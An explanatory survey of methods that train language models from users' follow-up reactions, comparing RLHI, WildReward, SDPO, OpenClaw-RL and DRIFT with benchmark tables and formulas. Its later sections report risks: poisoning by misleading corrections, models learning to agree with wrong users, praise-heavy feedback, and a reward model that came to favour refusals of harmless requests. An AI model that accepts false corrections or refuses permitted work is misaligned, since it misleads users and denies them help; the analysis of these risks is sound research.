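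To test the method, Jin and colleagues built WildChat UserEval from the last five conversations of each of 100 frequent users. They used OpenAI's o3 to compare the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, asking it to judge as the user would, based on a persona drawn from the user's earlier conversations.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Win rate against ChatGPT | With the persona also in the test prompt |
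|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites from scratch, without the user's follow-up | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's follow-up | 52.0% | 54.9% |

In the middle row, Llama wrote its second answer without seeing its first answer or the user's reaction. The WildFeedback experiments lacked this kind of control. The control achieved about 70% of the gain from 32.5% to 52.0%. The remaining 5.7 points are the best evidence in this line of work that the content of users' reactions helps.

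That advantage nearly disappears on standard benchmarks, where the judge has no information about the user. On AlpacaEval 2, guided rewrites gave a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%, compared with 34.7% for rewrites from scratch. The plain win rates differed more, at 38.5% and 31.0%, so the guided rewrites seem mainly to have made the model's answers longer.

Ten human judges, who each read answers to 50 messages, preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch, so their preferences don't show how much the complaints contributed.

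RLHI does not use a stronger model to write the revisions, but it depends heavily on a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to filter them. It discards revisions that score below the original answer, pairs in which the rejected answer is very short or scores very badly, and pairs with a wide gap in score. Guided rewrites reportedly gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with these filters, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. Most of the benefit therefore depends on filtering by a model that was itself trained on preference data.

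The reward model has an even larger role in RLHI's other variant, which covers requests that drew no follow-up. Llama generates 64 answers to each request, and the reward model uses the persona to select the best and worst as a pair. This variant scored 51.3% on UserEval, compared with 47.9% when the reward model did not use personas. Users' reactions affect the result only through the persona.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, a simulated user pointed to the first wrong step in each of 10,000 faulty solutions without correcting it, and Llama revised the solutions. Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is encouraging because a real student might write feedback like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." But real students are often wrong about where the error is. The simulated user was right because human annotators had already marked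 every step.

### When a complaint reveals a new wish

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the content of complaints helps, and their results are much less favourable. They took 1,000 exchanges with complaints from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers for each, a fresh one based only on the user's request and a rewrite based on the request, the failed answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored both answers twice, once with the complaint included and once with only the original request.

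| Share of comparisons won by the first-named answer | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against failed answer | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite against failed answer | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Rewrite against fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Original chatbot's next answer against its failed answer | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

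In the third row, the rewrite beats the fresh answer on LMSYS 48% of the time when the judge sees the complaint and 19% when it does not. The answers are the same in both cases, so the drop must come from hiding the complaint. Many complaints therefore seem to contain a wish that was not in the request, since a rewrite that fixed a defect, such as a missing part of what the user had requested, should also look better to a judge who had read only the request.

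If the tenant had originally asked only for a summary, the bullet points would be such a wish, and DPO would make the model less likely to write two good paragraphs for everyone who asks for a summary.

The same pattern appeared with a different judge. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two answers in WildFeedback pairs. Without a checklist, it often chose the model's ordinary answer over the one written for the user's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which complaints should apply to everyone making the same request, and it selected only about half.

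New wishes probably don't explain everything in Liu and colleagues' table. Even when given the complaint, the reward model slightly preferred the fresh answers, although only the rewrites had used the complaint. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini based its rewrites on drafts by much weaker chatbots and kept some of the drafts' faults. Those faults would lower the rewrites' scores whether or not the reward model was given the complaint, so they can't easily explain the drop from 48% to 19%. The reward model may also be bad at judging answers written for a later stage of a conversation.

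Some new wishes are still worth learning. One user in Liu and colleagues' paper gets a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis. The original request didn't mention labels, but nearly everyone wants them, so a model that added them unasked would save many people a second message. However, a single exchange doesn't show whether a wish is common, like axis labels, or personal, like a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Counting similar wishes across many users would help. Shi and colleagues did something like this to choose their test tasks, but not to choose their training pairs.

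Training on the rewrites gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers. They compared training on rewrites with training on fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts. Each training set had 20,000 conversations, and they repeated every run five times.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, rewrites | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, rewrites |
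|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, which has short hand-written questions, training on the rewrites helped in three cases out of four. On WildBench it hurt in all four, and Vicuna fell below its pre-training-on-rewrites score of 26.0. The WildChat complaints should have been especially relevant to WildBench, which draws on the same users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training a model to guess at unstated wishes makes it follow explicit requests less closely. The comparison of rewrites supports this, since the rewrites often answer something other than the request.

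Complaints could still show which topics a chatbot handles badly, even if a developer ignores their content. Liu and colleagues also tested this, by training on new answers to the prompts that had drawn complaints. This raised Vicuna's MT-Bench scores slightly and lowered Mistral's, and on WildBench it did no better than training on random prompts. One likely reason is that the complaints were about other chatbots, which may be weak on different topics.

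They also tried KTO, which trains on single answers marked good or bad and so needs no rewritten answers. It pushed the models towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. Vicuna's score hardly changed on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench. Mistral improved, especially on WildChat data, but far less than it did when trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

The disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Jin and colleagues' guided rewrites had a clear advantage only on UserEval, where the judge had information about the user's habits and would reward an answer that anticipated them. They also used a reward model to remove revisions that had made an answer worse, while Liu and colleagues trained on all of theirs. The models writing the new answers differed too. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, whose fresh answers were so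 much better than the logged ones that a complaint about an old Vicuna answer could do little to improve them. Jin and colleagues had Llama revise its own answers, so a hint could help more.

If a user expresses a new wish, it is safest to put it in the prompt of the training pair. A pair that teaches the model to write bullet points when the user wants them is sound. RLHI's personas partly provide this context, but they work best for lasting preferences and help little when a user wants bullet points just once.

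### WildReward: learning a score from single reactions

For WildReward, Peng and colleagues did without chosen answers by training a reward model on individual answers, each labelled with how the user had reacted. The labels came from gpt-oss-120b, which read English and Chinese conversations from a larger release of WildChat and assigned each reaction one of five levels of satisfaction. The examples show what the tenant might write:

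1. **Explicit rejection:** "This is useless."
2. **Error correction:** "I asked for three bullet points."
3. **Neutral ambiguity:** "What is a break clause?"
4. **Positive engagement:** "Great, could you draft a reply in the same style?"
5. **Explicit satisfaction:** "Perfect, thanks."

To find more satisfied users, Peng and colleagues looked for neutral messages that closely resembled a positive message no more than two turns away. They assumed that if a user is happy with one answer and continues on the same subject, the answer in between was probably fine too. This moved about 12,310 answers into the positive group, increasing its size by 29%. They checked the assumption on only 20 cases, and 90% supported it.

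These labels may not all come from users. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to rate the answer directly, upgrading a good one to positive engagement or downgrading a poor one to explicit rejection. Such labels are a language model's ratings, much like those in UltraFeedback. Peng and colleagues don't report how many there are, but their other figures suggest a good number. About a quarter of the labelled answers were positive even before the search for similar messages, whereas clear approval made up only about one in 18 of the non-neutral reactions in their first survey of the log.

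They then corrected the labels of proper refusals that had drawn complaints, which gpt-oss-120b found by checking whether the chatbot had refused and whether the request was harmful. These few hundred corrections helped greatly on harmful requests, as the previous section described, but made the 4-billion-parameter model favor refusals too often on harmless ones. It preferred the helpful answer to harmless requests 72% of the time, down from 97% without the correction.

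After discarding the remaining neutral messages, Peng and colleagues had about 186,000 labelled answers and renumbered the four remaining levels from 1 to 4. They trained the reward model by ordinal regression, a method for categories that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For an input x (the conversation, the request and the answer), the model estimates three probabilities: that the level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no questions, and the score is

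R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.5, which is the average level under those probabilities. The scale is the same for every prompt. Bradley–Terry scores need not be comparable across prompts, because the training fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

Peng and colleagues compared the result with eight reward models trained on curated preference data. The benchmarks measure the percentage of cases in which a reward model picks the better answer.

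| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best of the eight curated models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward is strongest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style or length. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long, wrong answers even when they look polished. But they built WildReward on Qwen3, which is newer than the models under most of its rivals, so the result could also come from Qwen3's greater factual knowledge. Training Qwen3 on curated pairs would have separated the two explanations. WildReward is well behind on RewardBench. It also has no advantage in predicting which answer people prefer, where data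 from real users might have been expected to help most.

New requests also cause problems for scoring, because a good answer gets a low label if the user then asks for something else. Strict labelling seems to reduce the problem. For one test, Peng and colleagues collected about 1,000 answers, half with positive and half with negative reactions, and two of the researchers removed complaints that reflected personal taste. This left 948 answers, so they rejected only about one complaint in ten. A labeller that defaults to "neutral" probably leaves out many of the follow-ups that RLHI would treat as feedback.

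Unlike a rewritten answer, a reward model can be used for training on new prompts. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts unrelated to WildChat. In the online version, Llama generated eight answers to each prompt during training, and the answers WildReward scored highest and lowest formed a preference pair. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a curated reward model, scored the answers. When Llama generated all its answers before training, the average rose only to 58.6. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's outputs becoming less like the stored answers as it learns.

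Of the three methods, WildReward relies least on curated judgement. It needs no paid comparisons, no stronger model to write answers and no existing reward model to filter them. It does need a capable model to interpret the reactions, and that model's preferences affect the data wherever the user's message was unclear. Both WildReward and RLHI gave better results when the same amount of data came from more users, which favours logs over a small team of annotators.

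WildReward still learns only from people who react in words. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes learning from actions such as copying, liking or sharing an answer, without treating inaction as dislike. It separates whether the user likes the answer (Y* = 1) from whether the user acts at all (T = 1), and assumes that a copy appears in the log only when both are true. An answer that nobody copies may be bad, or it may be a friendly remark that nobody has a reason to copy. A reward model trained on copies alone would learn to prefer text that people paste elsewhere, such as code or the tenant's summary, over an equally good answer that they only read.

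## Experiments that learn from the wording of the user's reply

When the tenant writes "I asked for three bullet points", WildFeedback and RLHI use the complaint to write a better answer, and WildReward turns it into a grade. In both cases, the policy is then trained without the wording of the complaint. DPO, for example, uses only which of two answers ranks higher. Two methods published in March 2026 use the wording directly in training and need no second answer. They rely on the fact that language models can often correct a mistake once a user has pointed it out. Both try to train the model to answer from the start as it would after a complaint.

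### Rereading an answer with the complaint in view

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) call their method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). Distillation trains a "student" model to match a "teacher" model's probabilities. In self-distillation, both are the same model, but the teacher is given extra information, here the user's reply.

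The method needs three things from a log: the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). It has four steps:

1. The model computes how probable each token of y was, given x.
2. The user's reply goes into the prompt, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The model writes nothing new. It goes through the old answer again and computes each token's probability under the longer prompt.
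4. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose in hindsight, and less likely if it fell.

The score for the i-th token, called its advantage, is

A_i = log( π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) )

where y_<i stands for the tokens before it. The update is the sum over all tokens of A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i), with A_i treated as a fixed number.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for a YES or NO answer. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

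| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have ended there. The last words get almost none, because they are easy to predict once the sentence has begun, even for a model that has seen the complaint. Making the comma less likely makes the alternatives more likely, and the main alternative is to end the answer.

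Unlike SDPO, DPO applies the same factor, σ(−s), to every token of the rejected answer. In this example that would do no harm, because "YES" and "YES, water is wet." share their first word, and the two pushes on that word cancel. But if a long answer contains one wrong sentence, the rewritten answer will usually differ from it in many places. DPO then lowers the probability of the rejected answer's good sentences along with the bad one, while SDPO can leave the good ones alone.

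Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that SDPO raises the user's hidden reward. It assumes that the model treats the reply as a Bayesian reasoner would, so that π(y|x, o) is proportional to π(y|x) p(o|x, y). They call their assumptions idealised, and this one fits complaints badly. Wordy answers provoke complaints like "I said YES or NO only", so a Bayesian reasoner who learned of that complaint would think a wordy answer more likely, and the comma's probability would rise. SDPO lowers it instead, because its prompt asks the model to use the message as guidance. The main support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

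### Results on real conversations

The main experiment used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, but not the preference pairs that GPT-4 had written for that dataset. The conversations provided around 50,000 user replies to learn from, and nobody sorted the complaints from the thanks or the new requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the training was off-policy and only approximates the method as designed.

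Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, ArenaHard-v2 tests it on difficult user requests, and MMLU-Pro tests its knowledge. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
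| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the changes are improvements, but many are under a point and have no error margins. Only Qwen3-4B made a large gain, of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best in models that interpret replies reliably and that smaller models get a weaker signal. Qwen3-4B's gain doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is the smallest of the four models, although it also lost 1.2 points on maths and coding.

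Simply imitating GPT's logged answers halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and lowered its IFEval score to 73.2, so the gains did not come from copying those answers.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of ones GPT-4 had picked out as containing feedback, its gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its maths and coding score fell slightly below where it had started. SDPO needs no stronger model to write answers, but its best results still depend on GPT-4's selection of conversations.

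Irrelevant replies seem to do little damage. In one example, a user who had asked for an email to a teammate next typed "What is 27*4?", and the advantages were close to zero throughout. In another, the user asked for an email to be rewritten in a formal tone, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores. These examples were hand-picked, but they fit the finding that random conversations did only modest harm.

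### Does the content of the reply matter?

None of these runs replaced the users' replies with a generic complaint, such as "That answer wasn't good enough." Without that control, it is hard to know how much the model learned from what users wrote.

In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) ran such a control on financial calculations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B its own failed solutions along with the correct results, and the model found the first wrong step in each solution and wrote a short critique of it. They then trained the model to continue from just before that step as it would if it could see the critique. Accuracy on 238 hard problems rose from 69.16% to 72.19% with these critiques, and to 72.52% when they replaced every critique with the sentence "Your mistake is conceptual".

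Yu and Gorlla conclude that most of the benefit came from finding the right place to intervene. The gains were only about seven problems, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of content. SDPO also relies more on users' replies, because nothing else in it locates the mistake. A generic complaint could not identify the comma after "YES" as the problem. Still, the result is a good reason not to credit SDPO's gains to the users' wording until someone runs the same control on real replies.

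### OpenClaw-RL: a grade and a hint from each reply

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that carries out tasks on its user's computer. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains the model behind such an assistant while people use it. One part of the system answers requests while others judge earlier answers and update the model, so the user never has to wait for training. The project is independent of OpenClaw's developers, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*.

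Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in whatever follows an assistant's action: an **evaluative signal**, which shows whether the action was good, and a **directive signal**, which shows what the assistant should have done instead. "Try again" is only evaluative, while "you should have checked the file first" is both.

A judging model extracts the evaluative signal by reading the answer and the reply and giving a grade r of +1, −1 or 0. It can do this several times and take the majority vote. Under its instructions, it counts thanks or moving on as success, and a repeated request or a correction as failure. It must also treat a request for a change as negative feedback, never as a neutral new instruction. A good answer therefore gets −1 even when the user asks for a change only because they have thought of something new they want, which Liu and colleagues' results suggest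 is common.

For the directive signal, the judge decides whether the reply would have helped the assistant answer better. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Give the summary as three bullet points." The original system runs the judge several times, keeps the longest hint, and skips the reply if no run produces one. The hint goes at the end of the user's request, and the model rereads its old answer as in SDPO. Wang and colleagues use a hint because a raw reply may mix a correction with an unrelated question.

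The combined advantage adds the two signals, where h is the hint:

A_i = w₁ r + w₂ ( log π_θ(y_i | x, h, y_<i) − log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) )

Both weights, w₁ and w₂, are 1 by default. The grade is the same for every token, so it partly brings back a problem that SDPO avoids, which is penalizing good tokens along with bad ones. If a hint changed the probabilities in the water example exactly as the reply did, a grade of −1 would lower the comma's advantage from −3.00 to −4.00 and that of "YES" from +0.10 to −0.90. Training would then discourage the correct word too, though less strongly than the comma. But the grade also lets the model learn from replies that are too short to yield a hint.

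### Simulated students, teachers and readers

A language model simulated all the users in OpenClaw-RL's personal-assistant experiments. In the first, a student used the assistant for maths homework and didn't want the work to look AI-generated. The assistant ran on Qwen3-4B, and training updated it after every 16 samples. The model that simulated the student also scored how well the assistant's first solutions to 36 problems suited the student's taste. The untrained assistant averaged 0.17.

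| Signal used | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Directive only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The hints accounted for most of the eventual improvement. On their own, they took longer to have an effect because few replies produced a hint. The Decoder reports that in a second experiment, where a simulated teacher wanted specific, friendly comments on homework, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.90.

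These scores measure style. They don't show whether the solutions stayed correct or whether real people would have noticed the improvement. The simulated users were also unusually easy to learn from, because each had one steady preference and kept stating it.

A revised version of the paper uses Qwen3-32B to play three users: a student who wants clear explanations, a teaching assistant who wants detailed grading and a teacher who wants kind comments. It also changes the method. The system now compares the model's four most likely tokens at each position, so it can directly encourage a token that the model did not write, such as the one that ends the answer after "YES". It picks whichever of three candidate hints changes the model's likely tokens least. It also limits each difference in log-probability to between −1 and 1, so the comma's −3.00 would count as −1.00.

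In a separate experiment that combined hints with rewards for correct results, responses without this limit kept getting longer until half of them reached the maximum length, compared with a fifth when the limit was in place.

OpenClaw-RL also trains agents on signals that don't come from users, such as error messages and changes on a screen. Grading each step as well as the final result raised the score from 0.17 to 0.30 on tasks with software tools, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks with graphical interfaces.

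OpenClaw-RL can learn from live users, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists it as doing so, but its published results on personal preferences come from simulations. Evidence from real users has to come from products such as the code editor Cursor, whose maker trains on live reactions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also simulated users in their experiments on personal taste. Qwen3-8B played a reader who liked short, casual summaries for beginners, and also judged the results. After 50 replies, it preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries to the untrained model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies more than 95%. When the reader's taste was reversed after 250 replies, Qwen3-4B soon adapted. The researchers instructed the judge to ignore factual accuracy, so a summary with factual errors could still win.

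### Keeping one user's wish from becoming everyone's default

Learning quickly from a few replies is useful in an assistant with one user, but in a model that serves everyone, it can change the responses all users get to suit one person's preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the request for a formal email to make the model more formal in future work emails, but many people write informally to their coworkers.

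Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, adapt SDPO to deal with this. Their method, SLIFT, first splits a reply into separate points. It then compares each one with the original request:

- **Fix:** every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy the point. If the tenant had asked for three bullet points, the complaint about them would be a Fix.
- **Spec:** some valid answers satisfy the point and others don't. If the tenant had asked only for a summary, the bullet points would be a Spec.
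- **Null:** the point gives no reliable guidance on the original request. "What is a break clause?" would be a Null.

SLIFT uses the Fixes and Specs to train two small add-ons to the same frozen model, and Nulls have no effect. The first add-on, which writes the answer, learns from the Fixes alone, using SDPO's comparison of probabilities plus a penalty for drifting from the model's usual behaviour. The second learns from the Specs and decides whether that answer needs a refinement that suits the present request. If it does, the first add-on revises the answer once.

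Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks, one of which is the dataset behind WildReward. The approach addresses the problem that Liu and colleagues found with new wishes, but it relies on the frozen model to do all the sorting. If that model mistakes a Spec for a Fix, the wish still becomes a default.

### When the user is wrong

All these methods depend on the model interpreting the user's reply correctly, and none of their formulas accounts for whether the reply is true. Suppose a model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user objects that it is Sydney. If the objection lowers the model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.97 to 0.40, the token's advantage is −0.89, and training makes the correct answer less likely when other users ask the same question.

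The damage depends on how readily the model agrees with users who are wrong. If it kept to its answer, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and it would learn almost nothing from the objection. If it tends to agree, training would carry that tendency from single conversations into its permanent behaviour.

SDPO has no filter like those in RLHI and the on-policy version of WildFeedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns from them directly, and call for stronger filtering.

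### Forgetting, over-agreement and variety

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested for forgetting in two ways. Qwen3-8B's scores on three older tests of knowledge and common sense changed by at most a quarter of a percentage point after training on the WildFeedback conversations. In a simulated run of 1,500 replies, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the user and the judge, the same model learned three compatible preferences, such as avoiding emojis, one after another without losing the earlier ones.

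Neither the SDPO paper nor the OpenClaw-RL paper measures over-agreement. One of the simulated users in the SDPO paper disliked flattering openings such as "Good question", but a model can drop those and still accept false corrections. In OpenClaw-RL, the model's comment on a student's work changed from "Correct answer: 189 hours" before training to several paragraphs of praise with emojis afterward. The student's work was correct, but nobody tested whether the comments stayed honest when the work was wrong.

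The two papers don't measure variety either. SDPO's loss lacks the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the first OpenClaw-RL experiments set that penalty to zero. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty helps keep answers varied.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) made the closest measurement in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They gave the teacher a correct solution to the problem, where SDPO would give it a user's reply. They compared this training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded all correct answers equally. The models answered each science question 16 times.

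| Model and training | Average share of answers correct | Questions with at least one correct answer in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

The self-distilled models were right more often on average than the GRPO models, but extra attempts helped them less. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of GRPO's advantage with 16 attempts could come from inconsistent guessing. A second task, finding a path through a network with several valid routes, supports the finding more directly, because the self-distilled model used the fewest kinds of route. More varied example solutions did not solve this lack of variety.

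*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes such results as a rise in average success and a fall in variety. But the figures compare two trained models, so they don't show how much variety either model lost during training.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain the narrowing with a formula for the policy that self-distillation would reach if it trained to the end:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp( (1/(1+β)) E[ log( π₀(y|x, d) / π₀(y|x) ) ] )

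Here π₀ is the starting model, d is an example solution, E averages over the examples, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. Suppose π₀ is twice as likely to write correct answer A as correct answer B. The examples are then more likely to resemble A, and giving the model these examples may raise A's log-probability by, say, 1 more than B's. With no penalty, the trained model would be about 5.4 (2e) times as likely to write A as B. Equal rewards for correct answers would have left the ratio at 2 to 1.

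Training on a user's reply instead of an example solution might narrow responses less. An example solution favours answers that resemble it, whereas many different summaries would satisfy the complaint "I asked for three bullet points". If the complaint made all of them more likely by the same factor, their relative probabilities would not change. But a model given the complaint may be more likely to write three bullet points in one particular way, and training would then strengthen that tendency. Nicolicioiu and colleagues caution that training on richer feedback may have different effects from the case they studied.

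## Experiments that pair complained-about answers with fresh ones

DRIFT (Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training) needs far less from a complaint than SDPO and OpenClaw-RL do. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, treat the complaint as a sign that the logged answer was bad and pair that answer with a fresh one written by the model being trained. The method doesn't need a stronger model to write the good answer or a reward model to select it.

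*Negating Negatives* (2024) paired answers sampled from the model in training with answers that human annotators had labelled unsafe. DRIFT later used the same kind of pairing, but with answers that users were dissatisfied with instead of answers labelled unsafe.

### The training loop

1. **Filtering.** The team collects the WildFeedback conversations in which GPT-4 found a dissatisfaction signal, and keeps the prompt and the failed answer from each.
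2. **Warm start.** The model trains with DPO for three passes over the 491 pairs in which one user complained about an answer and was then satisfied with a revision.
3. **Fresh answers.** The current model writes a new answer to every prompt from step 1. This becomes the chosen answer, and the failed one is the rejected answer.
4. **Training.** The model trains with DPO for a single pass over these pairs, with β at 0.1.
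5. **Repetition.** The updated model goes back to step 3 and writes a new set of chosen answers.

For the tenant with the landlord's email, the rejected answer is always ChatGPT's two paragraphs, and the chosen answer is the new summary the model writes each round.

DRIFT marks the fresh answer as chosen without checking that it is better. This is reasonable only if the model being trained usually writes better answers than the chatbot in the log did. Wang and colleagues' published code also uses the same file of complaints in every round, whereas users of a live service would react to each improved model.

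In the main experiments, the prompt for writing a chosen answer includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, both of which the printed algorithm leaves out. In this respect, DRIFT resembles RLHI's guided rewrites, and the chosen answer is not quite what the model would write from the request alone.

### How SPIN and IterDPO build their pairs

Wang and colleagues compare DRIFT with SPIN and IterDPO on two datasets, WildFeedback and UltraFeedback. In the table, "own answer" means an answer written by the current model.

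| Method | WildFeedback: chosen | WildFeedback: rejected | UltraFeedback: chosen | UltraFeedback: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Logged answer that satisfied a user | Own answer | The dataset's chosen answer | Own answer |
| IterDPO | Own answer, written with the complaint in view | Own answer, written without it | Own answer with the higher reward-model score | Own answer with the lower score |
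| DRIFT | Own answer, written with the complaint in view | Logged answer that drew a complaint | Own answer | The dataset's rejected answer |

IterDPO is a weak baseline in this form. On WildFeedback, it amounts to Shi and colleagues' on-policy recipe without the filter that discarded failed rewrites, and RLHI lost most of its benefit without such filtering. On UltraFeedback, IterDPO uses a reward model to rank its answers, but that model is small and old.

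### Results with real complaints

The team trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for two rounds. SPIN trains on answers that satisfied users, and there were only about 4,000 of them, so the team ran the other two methods once with about 4,000 complaints and once with all 11,000. Arrows show the change from round 1 to round 2.

Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
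|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.66 | 37.69 | 39.73 |
| Warm start only | 49.11 | 42.67 | 42.06 |
| SPIN | 42.86 → 37.86 | 26.21 → 20.56 | 34.09 → 29.00 |
| IterDPO, 4,000 | 47.07 → 48.94 | 41.55 → 41.18 | 41.35 → 40.14 |
| IterDPO, 11,000 | 46.31 → 46.17 | 40.36 → 35.76 | 39.85 → 37.06 |
| DRIFT, 4,000 | 51.06 → 51.06 | 42.73 → 43.79 | 41.41 → 41.49 |
| DRIFT, 11,000 | 50.61 → 51.69 | 43.90 → 46.64 | 40.32 → 42.72 |

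Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.08 | 36.65 | 43.58 |
| Warm start only | 54.93 | 40.25 | 45.78 |
| SPIN | 47.16 → 44.04 | 25.53 → 18.57 | 37.28 → 30.91 |
| IterDPO, 4,000 | 51.79 → 56.63 | 37.14 → 48.32 | 43.14 → 47.28 |
| IterDPO, 11,000 | 52.34 → 51.38 | 38.07 → 32.88 | 43.99 → 37.92 |
| DRIFT, 4,000 | 58.37 → 57.59 | 48.76 → 46.83 | 45.42 → 43.48 |
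| DRIFT, 11,000 | 57.27 → 58.30 | 48.63 → 45.33 | 47.46 → 44.93 |

On WildBench, DRIFT scores higher than both competing methods in every setting. The warm start barely changes the score, so the improvement comes from DRIFT's own rounds. The 7B model gains most on coding (from 45.00 to 50.28) and least on reasoning.

On AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, the warm start accounted for 4.98 of the 8.95 points the 7B model gained in win rate, and for 2.33 of the 2.99 points it gained with length controlled. Only two of DRIFT's eight length-controlled scores in the two tables are higher than the score after the warm start alone. The 14B model scored 44.93 after its second round on 11,000 complaints, below the 45.78 it scored after the warm start, and 43.48 after its second round on 4,000, slightly below the untrained model.

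So the 491 warm-start pairs improved this measure more than thousands of complaints paired with fresh answers did. This is a reason to look harder for warm-start pairs, even though they are rare.

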